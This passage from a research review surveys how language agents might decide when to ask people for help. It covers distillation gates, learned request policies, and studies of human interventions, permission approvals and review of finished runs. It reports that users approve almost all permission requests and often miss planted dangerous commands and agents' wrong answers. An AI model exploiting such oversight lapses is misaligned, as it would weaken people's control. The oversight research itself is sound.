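DASH-OPD, STI-OPD and MAESTRO all need the teacher's probabilities for the learner's text, whether or not the teacher then takes over. When the teacher is a model, this adds little overhead. On-policy distillation already requires those probabilities for training, and a model can score finished text much faster than it can write it, because it can score all the tokens at once.

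A human expert has no such shortcut and would have to judge every turn before the gate could decide whether to call them, which is already most of the work. These gates therefore save a model teacher some writing but would save a human expert almost no effort. EnsembleDAgger's original rule has the same problem in robotics.

Model teachers that return only text can't take part either, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for STI-OPD. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies these teachers, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) deals with the same restriction for web agents. They are the closest model equivalent of a person, although researchers can ask them for many answers to the same question at little cost.

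A teacher can also judge turns in words instead of probabilities. In *SAGE-OPD* (2026), the teacher reads the learner's turn and the environment's reply, then labels most turns "skip", "weak" or "strong". The label sets how strongly the learner trains on the teacher's guidance for that turn. "Skip" covers good actions and turns where several strategies are plausible, which a probability ratio would often flag as disagreement. A person could give these labels, but again only after reading the turn.

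Some signals require no expert. For example, a program can apply the repetition rule in DASH-OPD. Xia and colleagues also tried a rule that would keep the teacher going if the learner's next-token probabilities were too spread out just after the learner regained control. At the threshold they chose, this rule was never triggered.

### Choosing a run before anyone reads it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, choose what to send before the teacher sees anything. Their method, SR-OPD, compares the learner's failures with its own successes:

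1. The learner attempts each mathematics problem four times, and a program checks the answers.
2. SR-OPD keeps only problems with at least one right answer and one wrong one.
3. It compares the learner's hidden states, which are its internal activations, at 16 evenly spaced points in a failed attempt and a successful one. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. At each point, it measures how far the similarity has fallen below its highest value so far, then averages these drops over the attempt.
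5. It multiplies the result by a factor that favours short attempts and sends the failed attempt with the highest score to the teacher.

If the similarity goes 0.90, 0.95, 0.70, 0.95, the failed attempt strayed and then recovered, and the average drop is about 0.08. If the last value is 0.60 instead, the attempt never recovered, and the average drop is about 0.14.

With three pairs of models, SR-OPD used 3.46 to 5.02 per cent of the teacher input that standard on-policy distillation needs, and its average accuracy on six mathematics tests stayed within 0.1 points of the standard method's. Sending the teacher one attempt in four would alone cut the input to about a quarter. Most of the remaining reduction comes from skipping problems that the learner always or never solved.

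Chen and colleagues then limited several ways of choosing to about 5 per cent of the usual teacher input:

| Failed attempts sent to the teacher | Qwen, % | Skywork, % | Granite, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, from any problem | 36.14 | 40.02 | 14.05 |
| Random, from problems with mixed results | 36.55 | 40.49 | 14.39 |
| Short and confident, mixed results | 36.81 | 40.82 | 14.57 |
| SR-OPD | 37.17 | 41.23 | 14.98 |
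| Every attempt, with no limit | 37.48 | 41.88 | 15.18 |

Choosing runs at random, with a twentieth of the expert input, came within 2 points of full supervision. The simplest step for a team with little expert time is therefore to send experts far fewer runs. Better selection closed most of the remaining gap, but the evidence for the exact measurement used to select runs is weak. With three training seeds, Chen and colleagues couldn't show that tracking unrecovered drops beats a simple average distance, or that the successful attempt has to come from the same problem.

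This approach suits human experts better than the other gates do because it uses more of the learner's time to save the expert's. Chen and colleagues leave the extra attempts out of their cost figures, which is questionable when the teacher is a model but reasonable when a person's time is the scarce resource. Coding tasks often come with tests that can serve as the answer checker. The checker doesn't have to be perfect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of its verdicts at random, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

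But SR-OPD selects whole runs and doesn't locate the mistake within them, so a person would still have to read a failed 40-turn run to find where it went wrong. Comparing hidden states at the same relative position may also work less well for agents, since one run can be halfway through its edits when another is still searching for the file.

A bigger difficulty is that SR-OPD skips every task where all the learner's attempts fail, and those are the tasks where a person is most needed. If the learner sometimes solves a task, a team can train it on its own successful runs without human corrections.

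### A cheap model standing in for the person

A system that decides when to call in a person needs a signal that is available before the person reads anything. For robots, SafeDAgger gets this signal from a classifier that predicts when the robot's policy will disagree with the expert. For a language agent, a second model could score or judge every turn, and the system would call the person only when the result crossed a threshold.

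Much of DASH-OPD would carry over without requiring the person to supply probabilities. The stand-in's probabilities would replace the teacher's in the drift evidence. After the takeover, the learner could still score each of the person's actions, and it could regain control once it was likely to have chosen those actions itself.

The stand-in would have to predict where a person's help is useful, which can differ from where the two models disagree. If both models wrongly identify linter.py as the source of a bug, their ratio stays close to 1 and the person isn't called. Such shared errors are more likely when the models come from the same family or were trained on the same data. A stand-in that assigns higher probability to a different but equally good search order would call the person when no help is needed.

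*UOPD* has a good design for testing this. It uses replays to compare one teacher action at the turn its gate selected with one at a random turn of the same run. If a person replaced the teacher, the difference between the two success rates would show what the gate's timing adds. Making both corrections in each of 100 runs, at turn 20 on average, would take about 17 hours at the earlier rate of 5 minutes per correction.

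A stand-in that reliably finds mistakes may also be able to fix many of them. It would then make sense to let it take over first, run the tests, and call the person only if the task still fails. Human time would then go to the tasks that neither model can solve, which are also likely to take the person longest.

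## Can a language agent learn when to ask for help under a budget?

A language agent could also decide for itself when to ask a person for help. It could base that decision on the spread (entropy) of its next-token probabilities, disagreement among repeated attempts, a confidence score that it states in words, or the output of a network trained to predict success. None of these signals takes any of the person's time. To be useful for this decision, a signal has to be informative while the run is still going, and ideally it should identify the turn that needs correcting.

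Researchers usually score these signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful run. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

### Signals from the agent itself

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters answer hard research questions by searching the web. The models stated their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60, and combining them didn't help.

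A gate that calls for help at the halfway point whenever stated confidence is below 90 would catch 96 per cent of failing runs, but only 64 per cent of its calls would come in runs that go on to fail. Calling for help in every run would be almost as accurate, because about 62 per cent of all runs fail.

Li and colleagues think the signal is weak because agents often abandon one line of search and try another. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one such switch. Low confidence may therefore reflect an approach that the agent is about to drop anyway. Coding agents switch less often, and their actions leave lasting changes. On command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC for three models was better, at 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78, but relying on the signal would still produce many false alarms. The coding agents tested in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026)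 succeeded in 22 to 35 per cent of tasks, and all of them overestimated their chances.

A signal that works on one task can fail on a similar one. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals on completed customer-service runs. For one model, average token certainty had an AUROC of 0.84 on airline tasks but 0.40 on retail tasks, which is worse than guessing. Reward models trained to score answers or steps ranged from 0.28 to 0.71. The steadiest signal was the log ratio of the probabilities a model gives to its actions after and before reinforcement learning. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 across four models and both kinds of task, although the researchers chose the best way of averaging it for each use.

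Disagreement among repeated runs detects failures about as well. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran question-answering agents ten times on each question and used this signal to detect failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Repeating the runs takes more computing time but no expert time. In half of the tasks, one model's runs first diverged at step 2, when a person would still have very little to read.

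### Finding the turn that went wrong

These figures are for whole runs, and identifying the turn that went wrong is harder. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests stated confidence on multi-step derivations that go wrong partway through. Confidence distinguished steps before the error from steps after it with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60. The models' confidence in the whole derivation closely tracked their confidence in the current step, so it didn't fall as errors accumulated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that, in agent runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

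Software often misidentifies where an agent went wrong, even when it can examine the whole failed run. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tested methods for finding the earliest decisive mistake. Their own method, SOAP, found it in 23 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the data set, and most of the alternatives did worse. The people who labelled one of these data sets were themselves unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of cases, according to *DoVer* (2025).

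The main difficulty is that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. A wrong argument in a tool call may look plausible, while the error messages and failed retries that follow it are obvious. SOAP therefore gives each step a score for how unusual it looks, then adds part of the scores of later steps that depend on it:

new score of step i = S_i + γ × (weighted average of S_t over later steps t).

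The weights come from a language model's attention, which indicates how much each later step draws on step i. An agent in the middle of a run can't compute these weights because the later steps haven't happened yet. A gate that relies on the agent's own signals will therefore tend to ask for help some turns after the mistake.

### Toggling under a success threshold

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of learned requests. In a simulated household described in text, the agent has to find objects and bring them to a person, who may give ambiguous hints or move things around. The agents were GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All the helpers were software: a stronger model, a search that tries up to five candidate actions, or recorded ideal runs (the "oracle").

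A second Llama model learned to predict p(s), the chance that the agent will succeed from state s without help. It was good at recognising tasks the agent would fail. On the harder tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it classified 90 per cent of runs correctly, compared with about 77 per cent for always predicting failure. However, it used the lowest p(s) from all steps before the final one, so it made this judgement when the run was almost over.

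Min and colleagues then used the same predictor to ask for one step of help whenever p(s) fell below a threshold. With GPT-4o helping GPT-4o-mini, the agent succeeded in 45 per cent of tasks with 2.5 requests per run. Asking at random moments led to 48 per cent success with 1.2 requests per run. Thresholding did worse than random help in most settings. When the search helped GPT-4o-mini, for example, thresholding did better, with 50 per cent success compared with 32.5 per cent for random help.

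The threshold fails because control switches back and forth between the agent and the helper. When the agent gets stuck, p(s) falls below the threshold and the helper takes one good step. That step raises p(s) above the threshold, so the agent takes over, returns to its old plan and gets stuck again. LazyDAgger prevents such switching by keeping the helper in control for longer, but that may not be the best solution here, since in most comparisons single steps of help led to more successes per request than help for the rest of the task.

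A low p(s) shows that the agent is in trouble, but not whether one step of help would let it recover. Lin and colleagues call this missing quantity the intervention advantage, which is how much intervening now would change the outcome.

### A price for each request

Min and colleagues estimate what each request would achieve and set a price on it. Suppose success is worth 1 and each request costs r. Let S be the chance of success from the current state, and M the expected number of requests from now until the end of the run. The gate should make S − rM as large as possible. At each turn it compares two options:

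- If it asks, the chance of success is S_ask, and M_ask is 1 plus the requests expected later, in the states that help leads to.
- If it doesn't ask, the chance of success is S_no, and M_no is the number of requests expected later, in the states the agent reaches by itself.

Asking is better when S_ask − r × M_ask > S_no − r × M_no, which rearranges to

S_ask − S_no > r × (M_ask − M_no).

The agent should therefore ask only if the gain in success per extra request is greater than r. This deals with toggling, because M_ask is high when one step of help will soon require another. The paper's printed formula multiplies each M by the matching chance of success before subtracting, which doesn't follow from this derivation. The form above is also safer than a ratio, because M_ask − M_no is negative when asking now would save several requests later, and dividing by a negative number reverses the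 inequality.

For example, suppose a coding agent has opened the wrong file. It finds the right one with probability 0.2 alone and 0.7 with one step of help. If it doesn't find the file, the run fails. Once it has the right file open, it fixes the bug with probability 0.5 alone and 0.9 with help.

If r = 0.2, the agent should ask in the right file, because one request gains 0.4, which is more than 0.2. In the wrong file, asking gives S = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and M = 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Not asking gives S = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and M = 0.2. The gain is 0.45 for 1.5 extra requests, or 0.3 each, so the agent should ask there too. If r = 0.35, the agent should ask only in the right file, and if r is above 0.4, it should never ask.

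| Rule | Success | Requests per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask when p(s) is below 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Price of 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Price of 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.7 |

With the threshold, the agent makes its one request at the wrong file, where it is in the most trouble, and gains 0.25. Both penalties lead to larger gains per request, 0.40 and 0.31. But no penalty leads to an average of exactly one request per run, because the average jumps from 0.2 to 1.7 requests when the penalty r falls below 0.3.

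In practice, the probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from recorded runs:

1. The agent attempts each training task 21 times, with help at random moments. The chance of help at each step ranges from 0 to 1.
2. The system counts which states follow each state with and without help, and success predictors estimate the chances of success.
3. For a trial value of r, it repeatedly updates M and the ask-or-not decision for every recorded state until they stop changing.
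4. It compares the expected number of requests from the start with the budget, adjusts r and repeats step 3. This takes minutes and needs no new runs.
5. A language model trains on the resulting decisions, so that it can decide in states that weren't recorded.

The last step has its own covariate shift, so the gate, like the agent, had to learn from states off the expert's path. When the model trained only on states along the best path, it made more than three requests per training run instead of fewer than one, and success on test tasks fell from 63 to 50 per cent.

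### One request instead of eight

The main results are for the Llama agent with a stronger model as the helper. The first two columns of numbers cover the harder tasks, where instructions are ambiguous, and the last two cover plain pick-and-place tasks.

| When the helper acts | Success, % | Requests | Success, % | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 30.0 | 0 | 35.0 | 0 |
| At random, 10% of steps | 47.5 | 1.1 | 37.5 | 0.6 |
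| At random, 30% of steps | 50.0 | 2.9 | 50.0 | 1.5 |
| Success threshold, 10% | 42.5 | 1.0 | 32.5 | 0.6 |
| Success threshold, 30% | 42.5 | 1.8 | 57.5 | 3.2 |
| High price | 47.5 | 0.4 | 47.5 | 1.2 |
| Medium price | 62.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Low price | 60.0 | 2.2 | 64.9 | 2.9 |
| At every step | 67.5 | 7.8 | 60.0 | 4.6 |

On the harder tasks, one well-timed request per run was nearly as good as help at every step. However, there were only 40 test tasks of each kind. At the medium price, the learned policy succeeded on 25 tasks, while random help with a similar number of requests succeeded on 19. That is a lead of 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points. The lead was much smaller when the search was the helper. With 1.4 requests each, the learned policy reached 45 per cent and random help 43 per cent.

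The price also controls only the average number of requests, and only roughly. At the low price, the method predicted 1.1 requests per run on the harder tasks, but the agent made 2.2, which would give a supervisor twice the expected work. By comparison, ThriftyDAgger's quantile rule limits the share of steps at which requests can start.

If people gave the help, data collection, the first stage, would take the most time. Running 1,000 training tasks 21 times each makes 21,000 runs, with perhaps 50,000 to 90,000 helped steps, judging by the length of the test runs. At one minute per step, even the lower figure is more than 800 hours. A team could have a model help during data collection and save people for later, but the estimates would then describe what happens after the model's help, which may differ from what happens after a person's.

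### Questions to compliance experts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested an agent that asks real experts questions. The agent, ARIA, judges whether a customer of TikTok's payment service is the same person as someone on a watchlist. After a provisional judgement, it answers a fixed set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it assumed and whether it has seen a similar case. It then rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If its confidence is moderate or low, it asks a member of TikTok's compliance team, as long as the total cost of its questions stays within a budget B. In the tests, every question cost 1.

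The agent's weights stay fixed. It stores the experts' corrections, rules and explanations with dates, marks older rules that conflict with new ones, and looks up relevant entries for later cases. The test covered 11,846 real cases in chronological order, and 156 of them were true matches.

| How the agent chooses its questions | Matches found, B = 100, % | Non-matches cleared, B = 100, % | Matches found, B = 1,000, % | Non-matches cleared, B = 1,000, % |
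| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 79.5 | 69.9 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| Low confidence | 80.1 | 72.2 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| ARIA | 83.3 | 74.2 | 89.1 | 80.3 |

ARIA does only slightly better than asking when confidence is low. With 1,000 questions, it found three more matches and cleared about 200 more innocent customers. Some of that lead probably comes from how it stores the answers. When He and colleagues removed the self-questioning at B = 100, ARIA still found 81.4 per cent of matches and cleared 73.2 per cent of non-matches.

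ARIA also has no rule for saving questions for later. With no effective limit, it asked 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases. At that rate, a budget of 100 would run out within the first 400 cases. Each case is a single judgement, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-questioning can pick the right turn to ask for help in a long task.

### A cap on optional questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent to a fixed number of optional questions per task. Confirmations that company policy requires don't count toward the limit. Eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. People took part only as judges of the transcripts.

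The study also measures how demanding each question is. A language model rates its readability from 0 to 20 and its expected value from 0 to 10, and the attention cost of a conversation is the sum over all questions of

1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10).

A clear question about something only the user knows might score 18 and 9, for a cost of 1.2. Asking a user who has only one order which order they mean might score 18 and 1, for a cost of 2.0. When two conversations had the same number of questions, annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75 per cent of the judgements that weren't ties.

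| Cap on questions | Cut in attention cost, % | Share kept of what asking adds, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73 | 49 |
| 2 | 52 | 71 |
| 3 | 36 | 80 |

The agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of their total reward under these caps, but this makes the result look better than it is, because they earned much of that reward without asking for help. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a cap, reduced their use of human attention by only 16 per cent.

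A cap doesn't improve the questions. On telephone-support tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the agent checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This reduced the attention required from users by another 13 per cent, with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same check made results slightly worse for the same amount of user attention.

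### Help for the task and help for learning

In these customer-service tests and in the household tasks of Min and colleagues, help is used only to finish the current task, and the agent doesn't learn from it. A team that wants training data should instead value requests by how much the answers would improve the agent on later tasks. A user's shoe size may be essential to one order but useless for the next, while a correction that comes too late to save a run may still teach the agent to avoid a common mistake.

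The value of a correction for learning depends roughly on how many future runs there will be, how often they reach a similar situation, and how much the agent gains by handling it correctly. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake in one run in ten, and learning to avoid it would raise the success rate in those runs by 0.3. Over 1,000 future runs, that is 30 extra successes. If it takes 50 corrections to teach this, each is worth 0.6 of a success, even if none of them saves the run it was given in. The price rule would value those corrections at zero, so an agent following it would never ask for them.

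The best time to ask can also depend on whether the goal is to finish the task or to learn from it. To finish a task, the agent needs help while the run can still be saved. For learning, researchers can wait until the run has failed, look for the first mistake with a method such as SOAP, and ask for a correction there. Corrections early in training also help more, because every later run benefits. ARIA tends to spend its budget at the start, which may therefore suit learning, though it leaves no help for hard cases later.

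The form of the help also matters. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small model consults a larger one. When the larger model is allowed to give longer answers, the small model increasingly hands over the whole task. That may be the most reliable way to get an answer, but it produces a demonstration rather than a correction of the small model's own work.

An agent needs only the right label to settle one case, but ARIA provides some evidence that explanations help it learn to handle later cases. When He and colleagues limited the experts to labels, with 100 questions, the share of non-matches cleared fell from 74.2 to 71.4 per cent. That is about 330 cases, more than three times the number of questions, so most of the loss must have come from cases the experts never saw.

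Hoque, Chen and colleagues' experiments with simulated robot fleets come closer to a direct comparison. Their priority rule aimed to get the most completed tasks from human help, but the cube-turning robot hand learned more from help given at random. Resets may partly explain this. A team could run the same comparison with language agents by giving the price rule and random timing equal numbers of requests. It would measure success in the helped runs, then train one agent on each set of corrections and measure how well each agent does without help.

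## What is known about people correcting language agents?

In nearly all the language-agent experiments so far, a model has acted as the expert in place of a person. ARIA got its answers from human compliance experts, but it stored them as notes and did not update its weights. Most of the other evidence about people comes from studies of how they use agents or check the agents' work.

### When users step in

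For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Huq, Wang and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 20 tasks each on real websites with an agent's help. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a browser extension. It highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

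The CowCorpus data set has 400 runs, with 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions. The human count may also include pauses and resumptions, because the averages of 1.6 human actions per run on the shared tasks and 0.9 on the others imply only about 500 in total.

Users stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or kept repeating itself, and to deal with captchas and awkward menus. Sometimes they had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when the agent went against it. Some of these interventions would be more useful as training data than others. Correcting a wrong click should help the agent with other people's tasks, while the toothpaste correction teaches it one shopper's favourite brand.

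Huq and colleagues sorted the users into four groups:

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | Did they hand back control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The boundaries between these groups are tentative because they are based on only 20 people, but the differences would affect which corrections could be collected. Takeover users would mostly show the agent how to finish tasks, while hands-off users would supply almost no corrections, however many mistakes the agent made.

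### Predicting an intervention

Huq and colleagues then trained two open models to predict when a user would step in. At each step, the model receives the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". They trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251, and users had intervened in 37 of the test steps.

The paper reports that training raised the accuracy of Gemma, the larger model, by 61.4 points to 85.3 per cent, and that of the smaller model by 63.4 points to 81.7 per cent. But always answering "continue" would also be right 85.3 per cent of the time. The trained Gemma model raised 16 alarms and caught eight of the 37 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and no training, caught 21 but raised about 95 alarms, so neither model would be a reliable way to decide when to intervene.

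The researchers also built the smaller model into the browser agent, which then asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used this version and rated six statements about control, effort and speed. Their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than those the original participants had given the older agent. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and nobody was assigned to a version at random. People may also have preferred the new agent just because it interrupted less. In the offline test, the smaller model predicted an intervention at about 7 per cent of steps, so a version that asked for help at a random 7 per cent of steps would have been a useful comparison.

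No agent learned from the corrections. The models learned to predict when people step in, but the agent carrying out the tasks did not change.

### Interruptions and vetoes

Programmers let coding agents run without approvals more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

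Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users. A stretch typically lasts about 45 seconds and can include many tool calls. Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on stepping in when they see a problem, much as in human gating.

Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32 per cent of interruptions. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent the user already had enough help. RLIF would penalise the agent's last action in all these cases, so a team would have to sort the interruptions before training on them. Anthropic sorted these interruptions using Claude.

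People may also correct agents less often as the agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People can veto an agent's action with one click, but they often give the decision little thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. A classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

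The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result in support of making the classifier the default. Still, the testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The burden formula leaves out this kind of fatigue.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may think harder about a plan than about one command among dozens, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejections were justified.

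These results show a risk in methods that learn from a supervisor's silence. If such a method had trained on the commands in Anthropic's test, it would have counted 86 per cent of the dangerous ones as approved.

### Checking a finished run

A person who reviews a whole run has more time to think, but still misses many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

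In the first study, participants supervised three live tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist compared the result with the requirements and listed the agent's assumptions.

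| Summary | Wrong answers caught, % | Average time on wrong answers, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39 | 427 |
| Text with links | 52 | 294 |
| Checklist | 65 | 542 |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments suggest another reason. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

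The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a display close to the original and four with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record of the run. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9 per cent) with the first display and 37 of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the second. Average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds.

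The new display didn't help people catch more errors. The breakdown implies that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from fewer false alarms. With the new display, people took less time to catch an error (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), but they were more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). These results may be optimistic, because participants could use the web and many redid the task themselves.

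People judge agents' work better with explicit criteria. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI checked computer-use runs against a list of requirements. Depending on the agent, pairs of students agreed 89 to 99 per cent of the time on whether a run had succeeded. Both could be wrong, but such high agreement suggests that the list left little room for interpretation.

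### Finding the step to correct

It is harder to say where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to find the earliest decisive mistake that the agent never repaired. The failed runs averaged 156 steps. The students knew how each run had been scored and had model-written summaries of the steps to help them navigate.

When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50.3 per cent of cases and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent.

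Agreement is better on some other data. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa for the critical mistake was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer runs with more code. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people labelled each failed coding run, and kappa was 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted those labels because labelling entirely by hand was too expensive, and a shared draft makes agreement more likely.

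Corrections can still be useful when people disagree about where the first mistake is. DAgger needs only the right action at a state the learner visited, so two people who correct different turns may both give good labels. The location of the correction matters more for methods like the one in *InT* that also train on the steps before it. If someone marks the mistake 20 steps too late, the learner also trains on the mistake and the steps that followed it.

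People agree more about narrow questions on single steps. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether an agent's actions served the user's task, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke computer tasks into subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro* and asked people which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether it was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.99 for the four questions.

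An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the whole data set of 67,264 labels took over 5,000 hours. That is about 4.5 minutes per label, nearly four times the 1.2 minutes in the earlier illustration of labelling every turn. The runs could be hundreds of steps long, and a reviewer labelled each one independently before giving feedback. A simpler review can be much faster. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people took 8 to 12 minutes to check a whole run for hallucinations.

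Models can already do some of this labelling. Wang and colleagues scored labels from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the final human ones. A second person scored 98.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0 on identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at. The model did worse than the person on judging whether the step made progress (74.7 against 94.1) and whether the subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6). Judging all 305 tasks with the model cost about $250. People's time may therefore be best used to judge whether a step helps, which is also the information a gate needs.

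### Choosing what to show people

One way to save human time is to choose more informative examples. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps in mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They trained a reward model on these labels to score each step, but didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. The data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

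In "Let's Verify Step by Step", people mainly labelled solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to improve it. People labelled each solution only up to its first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing mainly wrong but convincing solutions makes labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. They measured this with labels from a large reward model, because repeating the experiment with people would have cost too much. For each problem, a small model scored how convincing 1,000 solutions were. Convincing wrong solutions made up 80 per cent of those selected, and the most convincing of the rest made up the other 20 per cent.

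The gain could be smaller with people. A convincing mistake may take them longer to find, and they may miss it for the same reason the reward model did. Magentic-UI participants similarly accepted errors when the process looked reasonable. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selecting model as new labels came in, but the retraining was unstable and did not improve the results.

Later work also stopped at the first mistake. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) explains that it is hard to say whether the steps after a mistake are correct. Agents add another difficulty, because there are often many good ways to do a task. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about progress towards subgoals, although they modelled their computer-use labels on PRM800K.

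### Supplying the right action

The annotators in *CUADebug* (2026) marked the step that caused a failure and described what the agent should have done there, because marking a step as wrong doesn't give the agent the right action. The description can serve as a hint, or someone can turn it into an action for training. All the annotators belonged to the research team, so outside experts may find the work harder.

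People also want to edit an agent's work. When Magentic-UI's agent requested approval for an action, users could only accept or reject it, and some asked to be able to propose an alternative. Others wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there. Such edits would be the kind of short correction that replay makes possible.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a computer-use agent with corrections that annotators make during its runs. At each step, the latest version of the model proposes actions with its reasoning. The annotator accepts one or writes a better thought and action, and the run continues from there. ByteDance uses the data for supervised fine-tuning and periodically updates the model and the tasks.

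This is the closest published counterpart to DAgger with people as the experts, but ByteDance doesn't say how many annotators took part, how long they worked or how often they overrode the model. The new agent completed 47.5 per cent of tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 42.5 per cent for its predecessor. It was also trained on other new data and with more reinforcement learning, and ByteDance didn't test a version without the corrections, so we don't know how much they contributed.

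ByteDance calls the data "strictly on-policy", meaning it reflects the situations the current model reaches. But an annotator who replaces a bad action before it happens prevents the situation that would have followed, so the data may contain few examples of recovery from mistakes. Annotators may also accept weak suggestions out of habit, as Claude Code users seem to do with permission requests.

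Writing the reasoning is also a problem, because people don't normally write down why they click something. In a pilot, ByteDance tried to add reasoning to recorded actions afterwards and found it almost impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. It then had people think aloud as they recorded demonstrations, and used language models to tidy the transcripts.

In *UI-Mate* (2026), a teacher model writes explanations for a person's recorded actions without changing the actions. The teacher gets the same history as the agent, and a check rejects explanations that use information only the annotator had. This reduces the risk of teaching the agent to guess, but an explanation may not be the person's real reason.

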